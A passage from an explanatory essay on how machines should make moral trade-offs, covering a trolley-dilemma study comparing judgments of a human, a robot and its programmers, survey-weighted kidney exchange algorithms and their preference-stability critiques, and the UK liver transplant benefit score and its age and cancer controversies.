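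Each participant read one of four versions. In the first two, either the repairman or the robot was at the switch, as in 2015. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, but participants still judged the robot. The fourth also had the programmed robot at the switch, but participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether they should do so. In every version, participants answered yes or no about both what was permissible and what should be done.

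| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no reliable difference between judgments of the repairman and of the robot whose engineers went unmentioned. Permissibility judgments were about the same for both, and a gap of 5.6 points on what each should do could easily be chance (p = 0.143, where p is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference). With about 250 people in each group, the uncertainty on that gap is between seven and eight points either way, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one of 13 points.

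Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice. Ratings were compared with those of the robot whose engineers went unmentioned. The programmed robot was rated 9.2 points lower on permissibility (p = 0.029) and 10.4 points lower on what it should do (p = 0.008). The engineers were rated 13.4 points lower on what they should do (p = 0.001) and 8.1 points lower on permissibility, though the p-value for permissibility was just above the conventional threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.053).

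The comparisons with the repairman are less conclusive. The programmed robot scored 9.3 points lower than he did on permissibility (p = 0.027), but the 4.8-point difference on what each should do was not significant (p = 0.233). The engineers scored 8.2 points lower than the repairman on permissibility and 7.8 points lower on what they should do, both marginal results (p = 0.050 and 0.058). The evidence that people judge engineers by a stricter standard than a man at the switch is therefore only suggestive.

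Chen and Xie registered their main analyses before they collected the data, so they can't have chosen flattering comparisons afterwards. But they made ten comparisons, and each added to the chance of a fluke. If we divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by ten, a strict correction, only the 13.4-point difference between the engineers and the robot remains significant. Chen and Xie describe the judgments about programming as "markedly more deontological", which seems too strong when more than 60 per cent of every group still approved of diverting the train.

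Every participant answered both questions, so the study also shows how individuals combine the two judgments. Eighty-nine people, about one in eleven, said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic case, the duty to save lives can outweigh the prohibition on killing without cancelling it, so these answers may not be careless. Another 43 people thought diverting the train was permissible but should not happen. This is less puzzling, since an act can be permissible even when it would be better not to do it.

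Chen and Xie's participants read about a robot that was already at the switch with four lives at stake, and judged what it might do there. They were not asked whether a robot should be the one to decide, so the 71.1 per cent who accepted the robot's action need not conflict with the aversion that Bigman and Gray found. Some participants still objected to the premise in their written explanations.

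### What bothered people about the programming

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the effect of mentioning the engineers. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, because engineers decide calmly and in advance about every future train, while a repairman decides once, under pressure, about the people in front of him. The other is that people object to delegating the decision to a robot, whatever the robot then does.

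Chen and Xie used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find recurring themes in a sample of participants' written explanations and then to classify all 1,002. They treat the results as tentative. Most participants in every group reasoned by counting lives. The share of explanations that the model classed as deontological was lowest for the robot whose engineers were not mentioned, at 17.3 per cent, and highest for the engineers, at 26.7 per cent.

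The objection that a robot should not make life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6 per cent of answers about the robot when the text did not mention engineers, and in 12.4 per cent when it did. This fits the delegation explanation, because mentioning engineers reminds readers that somebody chose to give a machine this decision. But the objection appeared in only 5.6 per cent of answers about the engineers, who had the lowest approval of all on what should happen. In 12.0 per cent of answers about the engineers, people distinguished killing from letting die, close to the 14.2 per cent for the repairman and well above the 7.2 per cent for either robot. Perhaps people objected to the programmed robot because it was a robot, and to the engineers because they were humans arranging a death.

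The standing-rule explanation is harder to assess. Thinking about a rule wouldn't obviously make people less utilitarian, since a rule that sacrifices one person to save four saves more lives the more often it applies. An experiment could test the explanation by telling some participants that the engineers' instruction would apply only to this train. It could also vary whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, since people may hold engineers less responsible for what a machine has learned. Chen and Xie wrote only that engineers had "programmed" the robot, which could mean either.

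Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference to the effect. Participants who gave more weight to whether an act is proportionate to its consequences were more willing to divert the train, and those who gave more weight to purity, meaning respect for sacred standards and decency, were less willing. Chen and Xie did not preregister these analyses.

### Three targets for alignment

The mine train shows that "human values" is too vague a target for value alignment. Chen and Xie distinguish three standards that a designer could use:

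- how people think a human should act in the situation
- how people think a machine should act in the same situation
- how people think a designer should program a machine to act in it

Research on the value fork had compared only judgments of the robot and the human. Suppose a mining company wants its repair robot to do what the public thinks right, and commissions a survey. When asked what a robot should do, 78.7 per cent of respondents favour diverting the train, but only 65.3 per cent do when asked what the engineers should program the robot to do. If the company relied on the first figure, public approval might fall once a newspaper explained that engineers had written the rule beforehand.

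Here the choice of standard would not change the robot's behaviour, because a majority favours diverting the train on all three. A shift of 13 points would matter where opinion is more evenly split, and it might matter more in dilemmas where people already disagree about humans and machines. The mine train case doesn't show which way the shift would go in those dilemmas. Mentioning the engineers made people more reluctant to sacrifice one miner for four, but in a dispute over a scarce drug, both sides could appeal to a moral rule.

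One argument for the third standard is that it describes what actually happens. Engineers program what the robot does at the switch, so a question that leaves them out may get an answer based on a false picture. But when people judge the engineers, they may also be objecting to having such a robot at all. That objection is relevant to whether the company should buy one, but it helps little in deciding what the robot should do once it is there. Chen and Xie don't choose between the standards. They argue that the choice is a moral one, which technical work can't settle.

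### Why people judge the two differently, and why studies disagree

Empathy best explains the difference in blame. Readers can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to bring themselves to kill someone, so they forgive the repairman who does nothing. They can't put themselves in the robot's place in the same way. Empathy would also explain why people allowed the human lifeguard to rescue either party. It doesn't explain so well any difference in what people think the human and the robot should do, because readers can understand why someone failed to act and still think he should have.

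Expectations about how machines reason might explain how people judge the choice at a fork in the track. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, it makes sense to want the robot to save as many people as it can. But a focus on outcomes can't by itself explain why people wanted the robot lifeguard to save one person and let two drown. Sundvall and colleagues' view that people expect robots to obey the relevant norm more strictly explains more of the evidence, though it predicts little until somebody has established which norm people find relevant.

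The hidden-programmer explanation has been tested less well than it may seem. If forks exist because the engineers are out of sight, mentioning the engineers should shrink a fork. Chen and Xie had no reliable fork to begin with, so they could not test whether it would shrink. On what should happen, the robot went from 5.6 points above the repairman to 4.8 points below him, and neither difference was significant. A better test would mention the engineers in a story that does produce a fork, such as one where the victim is used as a means or one about a scarce resource.

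Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what participants were asked. Studies of blame tend to find a difference between humans and machines, while studies of what the agent should do often don't. The results also depend on the dilemma. Kneer and Viehoff point out that a difference is unlikely to show up in a standard sacrificial dilemma, because most people already favour the utilitarian choice for a human, which leaves little room to favour it more for a machine.

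The robot's looks may also matter. Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for inaction than for the sacrifice, but treated a humanoid robot much like a human and tended to blame it more for the sacrifice. In the first experiment of *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, 624 participants saw realistic pictures of a human or one of four robots and judged its decisions in several high-conflict dilemmas. They condemned utilitarian decisions more when a creepy-looking robot made them than when a pleasant-looking robot or a human did. A second experiment, which showed only a symbolic image of the agent's face, found no such effect. Participants who read about a "state-of-the-art repair robot" without seeing one may each have pictured a different machine.

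People's beliefs about what a robot can do may also matter. Chen and Xie cite evidence that when people credit a machine with more ability to plan and act, they judge it more by its intentions, as they would a human. People probably imagined a less capable machine when they read about a "state-of-the-art" robot in 2015 than in 2025, which could be one reason why the original difference did not reappear. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the small size of the 2015 study is at least as plausible a reason.

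## Kidney exchange: turning survey answers into an algorithm's priorities

Kidney exchange is a real case of people deciding in advance whom a machine should favour. Two patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can trade donors, so that each receives a kidney from the other's donor. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands all use algorithms to find these trades. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) worked out how to base some of such an algorithm's priorities on the judgments of members of the public, and simulated how this would affect patients.

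### Finding the trades

The algorithm treats the exchange as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each patient-donor pair is a point, or vertex. An arrow, or edge, runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. Blood type rules out many edges. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, type A donors to A and AB patients, type B donors to B and AB patients, and type AB donors only to AB patients.

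A cycle is a closed loop of edges in which every donor gives a kidney and every patient receives one. Exchanges typically limit cycles to two, three or four pairs, because surgeons have to perform all of a cycle's transplants at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once his own patient had a kidney. A chain starts with an altruistic donor who has no paired patient. She gives to a stranger, whose donor gives to the next patient, and so on.

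Since nobody can donate two kidneys, each pair can take part in only one cycle or chain, and this makes the problem hard. Among 200 pairs there could be up to 19,900 two-way swaps and 2.6 million three-way cycles, and choosing any one of them rules out all the others that share a pair with it. If cycles can include three or more pairs, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is sure to solve every large case quickly. Exchanges therefore write it as an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem that specialised software often solves well in practice:

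$$\max \sum_{c} w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \,\ni\, v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v$$

Here *x*<sub>c</sub> is 1 if cycle or chain *c* goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Every possible transplant has a weight, and *w*<sub>c</sub> is the sum of the weights in *c*. The software looks for the set of cycles and chains with the largest total weight, under the constraint that each pair can be in at most one of them. If all the weights are 1, the software maximises the number of transplants.

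In practice, a committee often sets other weights, and Freedman and colleagues complain that the process tends to be opaque and ad hoc. They cite a 2015 policy proposal for the US exchange. At the time, the exchange's weights already depended on factors such as which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had ever donated an organ.

### Breaking a tie

In a small example from the paper, a patient, Anna, has blood type A and her donor has type B. Two other patients, Boris and Beth, have type B and their donors have type A. Anna can swap donors with Boris or Beth, but not both, because her donor has only one kidney to give. Two patients will receive a kidney, and a moral priority can decide whether Boris or Beth goes without.

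With equal weights, both swaps are worth 2, and the choice between them depends on incidental details of the software. If Boris has a slightly higher weight than Beth, he gets the kidney. Anna's weight makes no difference, since she is in both swaps.

Freedman and colleagues used patients' personal characteristics only to break ties of this kind. If an exchange must choose between a three-way cycle and a two-way swap that share a pair, their algorithm always takes the three-way cycle, even if the public would most like to save the patient who loses out. The researchers thought it inappropriate to use the survey answers for such a choice, because participants had never compared one patient with two. But putting the number of transplants first is also a moral priority, and one that the participants had not chosen.

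### From survey answers to scores

In the first survey, 100 people on the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk each named four attributes that a new policy for allocating kidneys "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. For health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5, and for general health problems unrelated to the kidneys they were 44 and 9. Having dependents was fourth, with 18 and 5, and criminal record was fifth, with 9 and 4. Freedman and colleagues kept the first three attributes.

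These counts partly reflect what came to people's minds. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. People thinking about health policy may not have thought of criminal records, even if many would have answered yes to a direct question about them.

For the second survey, Freedman and colleagues gave each of the three attributes two values, which made eight patient profiles. They showed another 289 people all 28 pairs of profiles and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney.

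| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
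| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than skin cancer did. A 30-year-old heavy drinker still ranked above a 70-year-old who hardly drank, unless the younger patient had also had cancer.

The scores in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank players by the results of their matches. It gives each profile *i* a score *p*<sub>i</sub> and assumes that the probability of someone choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is

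$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all 8,092 choices. For example, a 30-year-old who rarely drank but has had skin cancer scores 0.236, and a 30-year-old who drank heavily but is otherwise healthy scores 0.103. The model predicts that a participant will choose the first over the second with a probability of 0.236/(0.236 + 0.103), or about 70 per cent.

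The fit is usually imperfect because there are fewer scores than pairs. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients. If 63 people out of 100 prefer *a* to *b*, 72 prefer *a* to *c* and 58 prefer *b* to *c*, the best scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. Only the ratios between scores matter, so one score can always be 1.

The first profile's score is more than four times the second's because few people chose against it, not because they thought that patient's life was worth four times as much. If everyone slightly preferred one profile to another, the model would push the two scores as far apart as if everyone strongly preferred it.

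### What the scores changed

The adapted algorithm runs the integer program twice. The first run uses equal weights and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, *Q*. The second run replaces the equal weights with the patients' scores and adds the condition

$$\sum_{c} |c|\, x_c \ge Q$$

where |*c*| is the number of pairs in *c*. No patient therefore gains a kidney at the cost of a smaller total that day. If Boris is the 30-year-old who has had skin cancer and Beth is a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, the second run picks Boris, since 0.236 is more than 0.070.

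Freedman and colleagues compared this adapted algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Pairs arrived and left every day, and half of the planned matches fell through, as real ones often do for medical or practical reasons. Both algorithms matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall. The standard one matched every profile at about that rate, while the adapted one matched patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular.

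Nearly all of the change was among hard-to-match pairs, those with a type O patient, a type AB donor or both. Other pairs did well under either algorithm, presumably because they have enough possible trades that they seldom depend on a tie-break. The public's preferences would therefore most affect patients whose blood type already puts them at a disadvantage. A 70-year-old heavy drinker could lose much of his chance of a transplant if he had type O blood, but his chance would barely change if he had type AB. Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this is a reason for or against using such priorities.

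Freedman and colleagues got almost the same results when they kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993. This is reassuring, given how easily the scores mislead, but the exact scores could still matter in some exchanges. Suppose an exchange can save either the patients with the most and least popular profiles or those with the second and third most popular. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against 0.339), but the second does under the evenly spaced weights (1.997 against 1.993). Such choices were evidently too rare in the simulations to make much difference.

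### People who disagree with one another

Fixed scores turn a majority's preference into a rule without exceptions. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 9 per cent of participants would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer over the most popular profile, but the algorithm always picks the most popular profile when the choice is only between those two.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposed giving minority views some influence. Using the same survey data, she estimated how the weights that people put on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. In this model, the value of a patient with attributes *X* is

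$$U = X^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

where *β* contains one person's weights for the three attributes, *μ* contains the average weights, *Σ* describes how people's weights vary around those averages, and *ε* is random error. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a *β* at random and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw has nothing to do with the donor's own opinions. In effect, a randomly chosen member of the public sets the priorities for each donor's kidney, though the number of transplants still comes first.

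Freedman compared the algorithms by the rank of each recipient's profile, from 1 to 8, in the ranking drawn for that donor. Over 50 simulated runs, the median rank was 3.24 for the new algorithm, 3.66 for the one with fixed scores and 4.06 for the one with no priorities. However, this measure favours the new algorithm because it is based on the same rankings that the algorithm used to make the matches.

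How often patients with each profile received a kidney is more informative. With fixed scores, patients with the most popular profile almost always got one. The new algorithm still favoured the popular profiles, but less strongly, so patients whom most people rank low had a better chance. Two patients with identical profiles may now have different outcomes because of a random draw. The draw is no more arbitrary than the standard algorithm's way of breaking ties, though some people will still find it arbitrary.

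### People who change their answers

Each person in the 2020 survey compared each pair of profiles only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when a comparison is repeated. Three of them had worked on the 2020 algorithm. They ran two studies in which participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the attributes shuffled. The results cover only participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

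Stability was the percentage of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that favoured the patient she chose more often, so it could not fall below 50. In the second study, it averaged over 99 per cent for three easy comparisons and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent for three controversial ones. In one controversial comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six comparisons. If someone's stability is 86 per cent and her changes are random, two randomly picked answers she gave to the same comparison will conflict about a quarter of the time.

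People don't seem to change their answers out of carelessness. In the comparison just described, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 when they kept to it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each attribute and added up the weights to score each patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often people changed their answers to the controversial comparisons (the gap between scores correlated with stability at 0.43).

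A model also learns most from close calls, since they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Some participants may have been indifferent, and so could choose a different patient each time without changing their minds. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the choice still matters to the patients, so a tool for allocating kidneys should model indifference explicitly.

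They also trained a separate model on each session. In the second study, two models of the same person chose the same patient in 79.6 per cent of all possible comparisons, hardly more than models of two different people (73.4 per cent). More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person may come from the modelling rather than from people's inconsistency, because models trained on the answers of a simulated participant who followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time.

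*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to repeated comparisons changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. Consistency depended on how far the attributes conflicted, not on how many differed. People were most consistent when seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when two favoured each patient and the other four were equal.

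Some of these participants seemed to consider fewer attributes as the sessions went on, while others changed their answers with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention. But a record of choices alone doesn't show why an answer changed.

Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tried to improve predictions by giving a model a measure of how stable each participant's answers were. They appear to have used the same survey data as Boerstler and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence. Accuracy changed little, rising by up to 0.2 percentage points or falling by up to 0.7, depending on the dataset and the type of model. This is not very surprising, because knowing that someone often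 wavers doesn't show which patient they will choose next. Sheraz and colleagues call their results "somewhat mixed" but still see strong theoretical reasons to look for stable preferences.

Unstable answers probably harm the 2020 algorithm less than they harm a tool that imitates one doctor or patient. If a tenth of all answers flip at random, a majority of 60 per cent only shrinks to 58. The simulations also depended mainly on the order of the profiles. But random changes can obscure a very narrow majority, such as the 52.9 per cent of choices that favoured the first patient in the controversial comparison. And if many people start to ignore the same attribute as they tire, their changes won't cancel out.

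### What simple models leave out

A model may predict people's choices well and still misrepresent how they make them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans to find out how people reason. The interviewees imagined being community members of a hospital committee, said which attributes should matter, and talked through three comparisons of patients, two of which were among the controversial comparisons that Boerstler and colleagues had used.

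Many models of moral choice assume that people add up weighted differences between the options. In the case of two kidney patients, A and B, this means that

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_{F} \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

where *A*<sub>F</sub> and *B*<sub>F</sub> are the patients' values for attribute *F* and *β*<sub>F</sub> is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the extra assumption that each attribute contributes separately to a patient's score. It implies that a second child counts exactly as much as a first, and that a sixth year on the waiting list counts as much as a second.

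Ten of the interviewees reasoned in ways that don't fit this, such as by using thresholds. One saw dependents as "more binary", because losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others let one attribute change the importance of another, for example by counting dependents only if they were young.

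When a comparison was hard, some interviewees decided by a single attribute. Given the same two patients, one person chose whoever would live longer with the kidney and another chose whoever had waited longer. Others gave each patient points, much as the formula assumes. While explaining their views, four interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began using them to judge how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

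Part of this criticism does not apply to the scores from 2020. Freedman and colleagues estimated a separate score for each of the eight profiles, so heavy drinking could count for more in a young patient than in an old one. Each attribute had only two values, so there were no thresholds to miss either. But this approach quickly becomes impractical as attributes and values are added. Four attributes with three values each, as in the first study by Boerstler and colleagues, make 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs, far too many to ask every participant about. Researchers then need a simplifying assumption about how attributes combine, usually that their effects add up.

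The interviews also show that people can consider the same attribute for different reasons. Some considered a patient's past drinking because it might predict how well he would look after a new kidney, while others thought he bore some responsibility for his illness. Both groups would choose the patient who rarely drank, so their answers would produce the same score. Evidence that former heavy drinkers do just as well after a transplant should change the first group's answers but not the second's. An exchange that had only the scores could not tell whether to revise them in response to such evidence.

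Keswani and colleagues suggest models that apply a person's rules first and use weighted sums only when the rules don't decide the case. They acknowledge that covering every situation might take an unmanageable number of rules, and that the rules would have to differ from person to person. They have not shown that such models would work better. Three comparisons per person are too few to test them, and people's explanations may not match how they decide.

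Boerstler and colleagues' simple models of individual participants predicted about 90 per cent of choices correctly, though many of the comparisons were probably easy. Keswani and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is not enough, because people are unlikely to trust a machine that weighs their values in a way they don't recognise. This matters most for the patient who loses a close decision, because citing weights that nobody actually used would not justify the outcome.

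### From a proof of concept to a real exchange

Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. A real policy would have to distinguish more than two ages. Whoever set the priorities would need expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, and patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff would have to take part. They leave open the best mix of people, and point out that medical training doesn't obviously help anyone judge how much a patient's small children should count. They claim that no fundamental technical obstacle stands in the way, and expect hard-to-match patients to gain or lose most in a real exchange, as they did in the simulations.

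They defend asking about attributes first as a partial protection against bias. If the profiles never mention race, the algorithm can't learn to favour patients of one race directly. They concede that subtler bias could remain. Some interviewees worried about this too, and were reluctant, for example, to count obesity against a patient because it can result from poverty or genes.

The surveys also described a different situation from the one the algorithm handles. Participants read about the waiting list, where most kidneys come from donors who have died, and imagined a single kidney and two patients. In an exchange, every patient brings a donor whose kidney will help somebody else. People who know this might care less about a patient's drinking, or they might answer the same way, but the surveys can't show which.

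The later papers call for changes in how researchers ask people for their views. Boerstler and colleagues argue that policies on such grave matters should not be based on studies that never check whether answers change over time. The interview study recommends adding short discussions to surveys, and suggests citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public deliberate until they agree on a policy. An assembly could reveal people's reasons as well as their choices, but it would involve far fewer people than a survey can.

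Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and one liked that "the computer can do the cold math" and spare people the guilt. But 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight, and several wanted a human to make the final decision, much as most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred a doctor to decide about Jason's operation. No committee could compare the millions of possible cycles in a large exchange by hand, but people can set the priorities beforehand and check the proposed matches afterwards. Surgeons already turn some matches down.

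## The United Kingdom's liver offering scheme

Freedman and colleagues tested their kidney priorities only in simulations. In the United Kingdom, a statistical formula has ranked real patients for liver transplants since March 2018, when the public body NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. The scheme's priorities come mainly from predictions of how long patients will live, not from a survey.

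Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the earlier system offered a liver to a transplant centre according to where the donor came from, and the centre chose a recipient by estimated need. According to NHS England (2017), most centres favoured patients with higher severity scores, which doctors calculate from blood tests. Local teams were therefore already using statistics to guide their choice of recipient.

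A working group began to look for a replacement in 2013. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes the group's goal as the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. Ranking by need prioritises the patient expected to die soonest without a transplant, and ranking by utility prioritises the patient expected to live longest with one. Ranking by benefit uses the difference between these two predicted survival times. In simulations described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life, and the group recommended it in 2014.

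### How the score works

When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient. The score is how long she can expect to live with this liver, minus how long she can expect to live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood results and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor, such as age and cause of death.

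The predictions cover only the next five years. If *S*(*t*) is the probability that a patient is still alive after *t* years, the score is

$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the average number of years that a patient like her would live out of the next five, so neither can be more than five.

In an invented example, an older patient can expect to live 1.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, so he scores 3.5. A younger patient can expect 3.0 years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, so she scores 1.8, and he gets the liver. If we drop the five-year limit and count all the years they can expect to live, he would gain 11 years from a transplant (12 instead of 1) and she would gain 30 (35 instead of 5).

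The limit alone puts her behind. Even if the transplant were certain to keep her alive for decades, she couldn't score more than 2.0, because without it she is already expected to live 3.0 of the five years that count.

Real scores seem to behave similarly. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival with one is around 4.5 years for most groups. Because this figure varies so little, the ranking depends mainly on the number subtracted from it, which is expected survival without a transplant. They conclude that a system designed to measure benefit mostly measures need.

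One could defend that result because the older patient in the example will probably die soon without this liver, while the younger one may live to receive another. A limit also prevents old people from always losing to younger ones merely because they have fewer years left. But the designers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and data for longer periods were not, according to the passage that Narayanan and colleagues quote.

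A patient group objected to the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It argued that the formula would underestimate the benefit to younger patients and ignore the years they lose if they die waiting. It also said that a long wait can disrupt a young person's career and plans for a family.

### What clinicians still decide

The scheme allocates some livers without using the score. Patients in immediate danger come first, in order of waiting time, followed by several smaller groups, such as people who also need a new heart or lungs. Of the livers that reach the remaining adults, a random draw reserves about a tenth for patients with less typical liver disease, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. If a donor died after their circulation stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, whose clinicians choose the recipient as they did before 2018.

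NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period up to September 2025, reports that patients received 2,389 livers through the score. UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants in that period, so the score determined the recipient in a little over a third of them.

The scheme only determines who gets an offer. The patient's surgeon then has 45 minutes to decide whether to accept, weighing the risks of this liver against those of waiting for another. If the surgeon declines, the centre can't give the liver to another of its patients, and the offer goes to the next person in the ranking. Patients received a median of two named offers each, and one received 34.

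The scheme gives clinicians less power than they would have if the machine only advised them, which is the arrangement most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred. A surgeon can refuse a liver on a patient's behalf but can't move her up the list. A *Financial Times* investigation, summarised by Narayanan and colleagues, found that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal against it. However, the scheme's written policy refers to arrangements for exceptional cases that its rules don't cover.

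### The dispute over cancer and age

The first published challenge to the score, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2023), concerned patients with cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the formula predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who did not have cancer. Longer expected survival without a transplant means a lower score, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme for most of its first three years.

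The designers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different data sources. The cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other respects. The fault appeared only when someone compared the two models' predictions for the same patient.

A commenter on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues thinks the criticism ignores medical reasons for the difference. He cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and others, who pointed out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but not telling a patient that cancer improves her chances of surviving without a transplant.

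In November 2023, the *Financial Times* investigation brought the question of age to a wider public. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the *Lancet* paper, and his team, and used it to see how much her age counted against her.

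Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill" they were. The five-year limit alone can't explain this. If the younger patient in the invented example also had only 1.0 year to live without a transplant, she would score 3.8 and get the liver. Trivedi's claim could be true only if the formula also predicted that very ill young people survive much longer than older people in a similar condition.

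NHS Blood and Transplant replied that his claim was wrong. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the highest score in the country, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures show that young adults can get a liver through the score, but not that they have a fair chance of getting one. To judge that, one would need to know how many were waiting and how ill they were.

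The scheme seems to have widened an existing gap in waiting times between younger and older patients, which supports a weaker version of the complaint. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. According to Personnel Today's account of the same investigation, people aged 26 to 39 already waited about 40 days longer before the algorithm was introduced.

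### Deaths on the waiting list

NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme mainly by arguing that it saves lives. Its review records what had happened to adult patients, excluding the most urgent cases, one year after they joined the list.

| Joined the list | Transplanted | Died or became too ill | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
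| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

Among all patients in the review, 10.9 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year under the old system, compared with 8.6 per cent under the new one. After two years the difference was smaller, 12.9 per cent against 11.1. The one-year improvement is impressive because the share of patients who received a transplant within a year also fell, from 67 to 64 per cent.

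The score may not be the only cause of the improvement. The new scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped the sickest patients in areas that had been short of livers. The review found no significant change in survival one year after a transplant, which fits their argument that the part of the formula that predicts survival with a new liver hardly affects who gets one.

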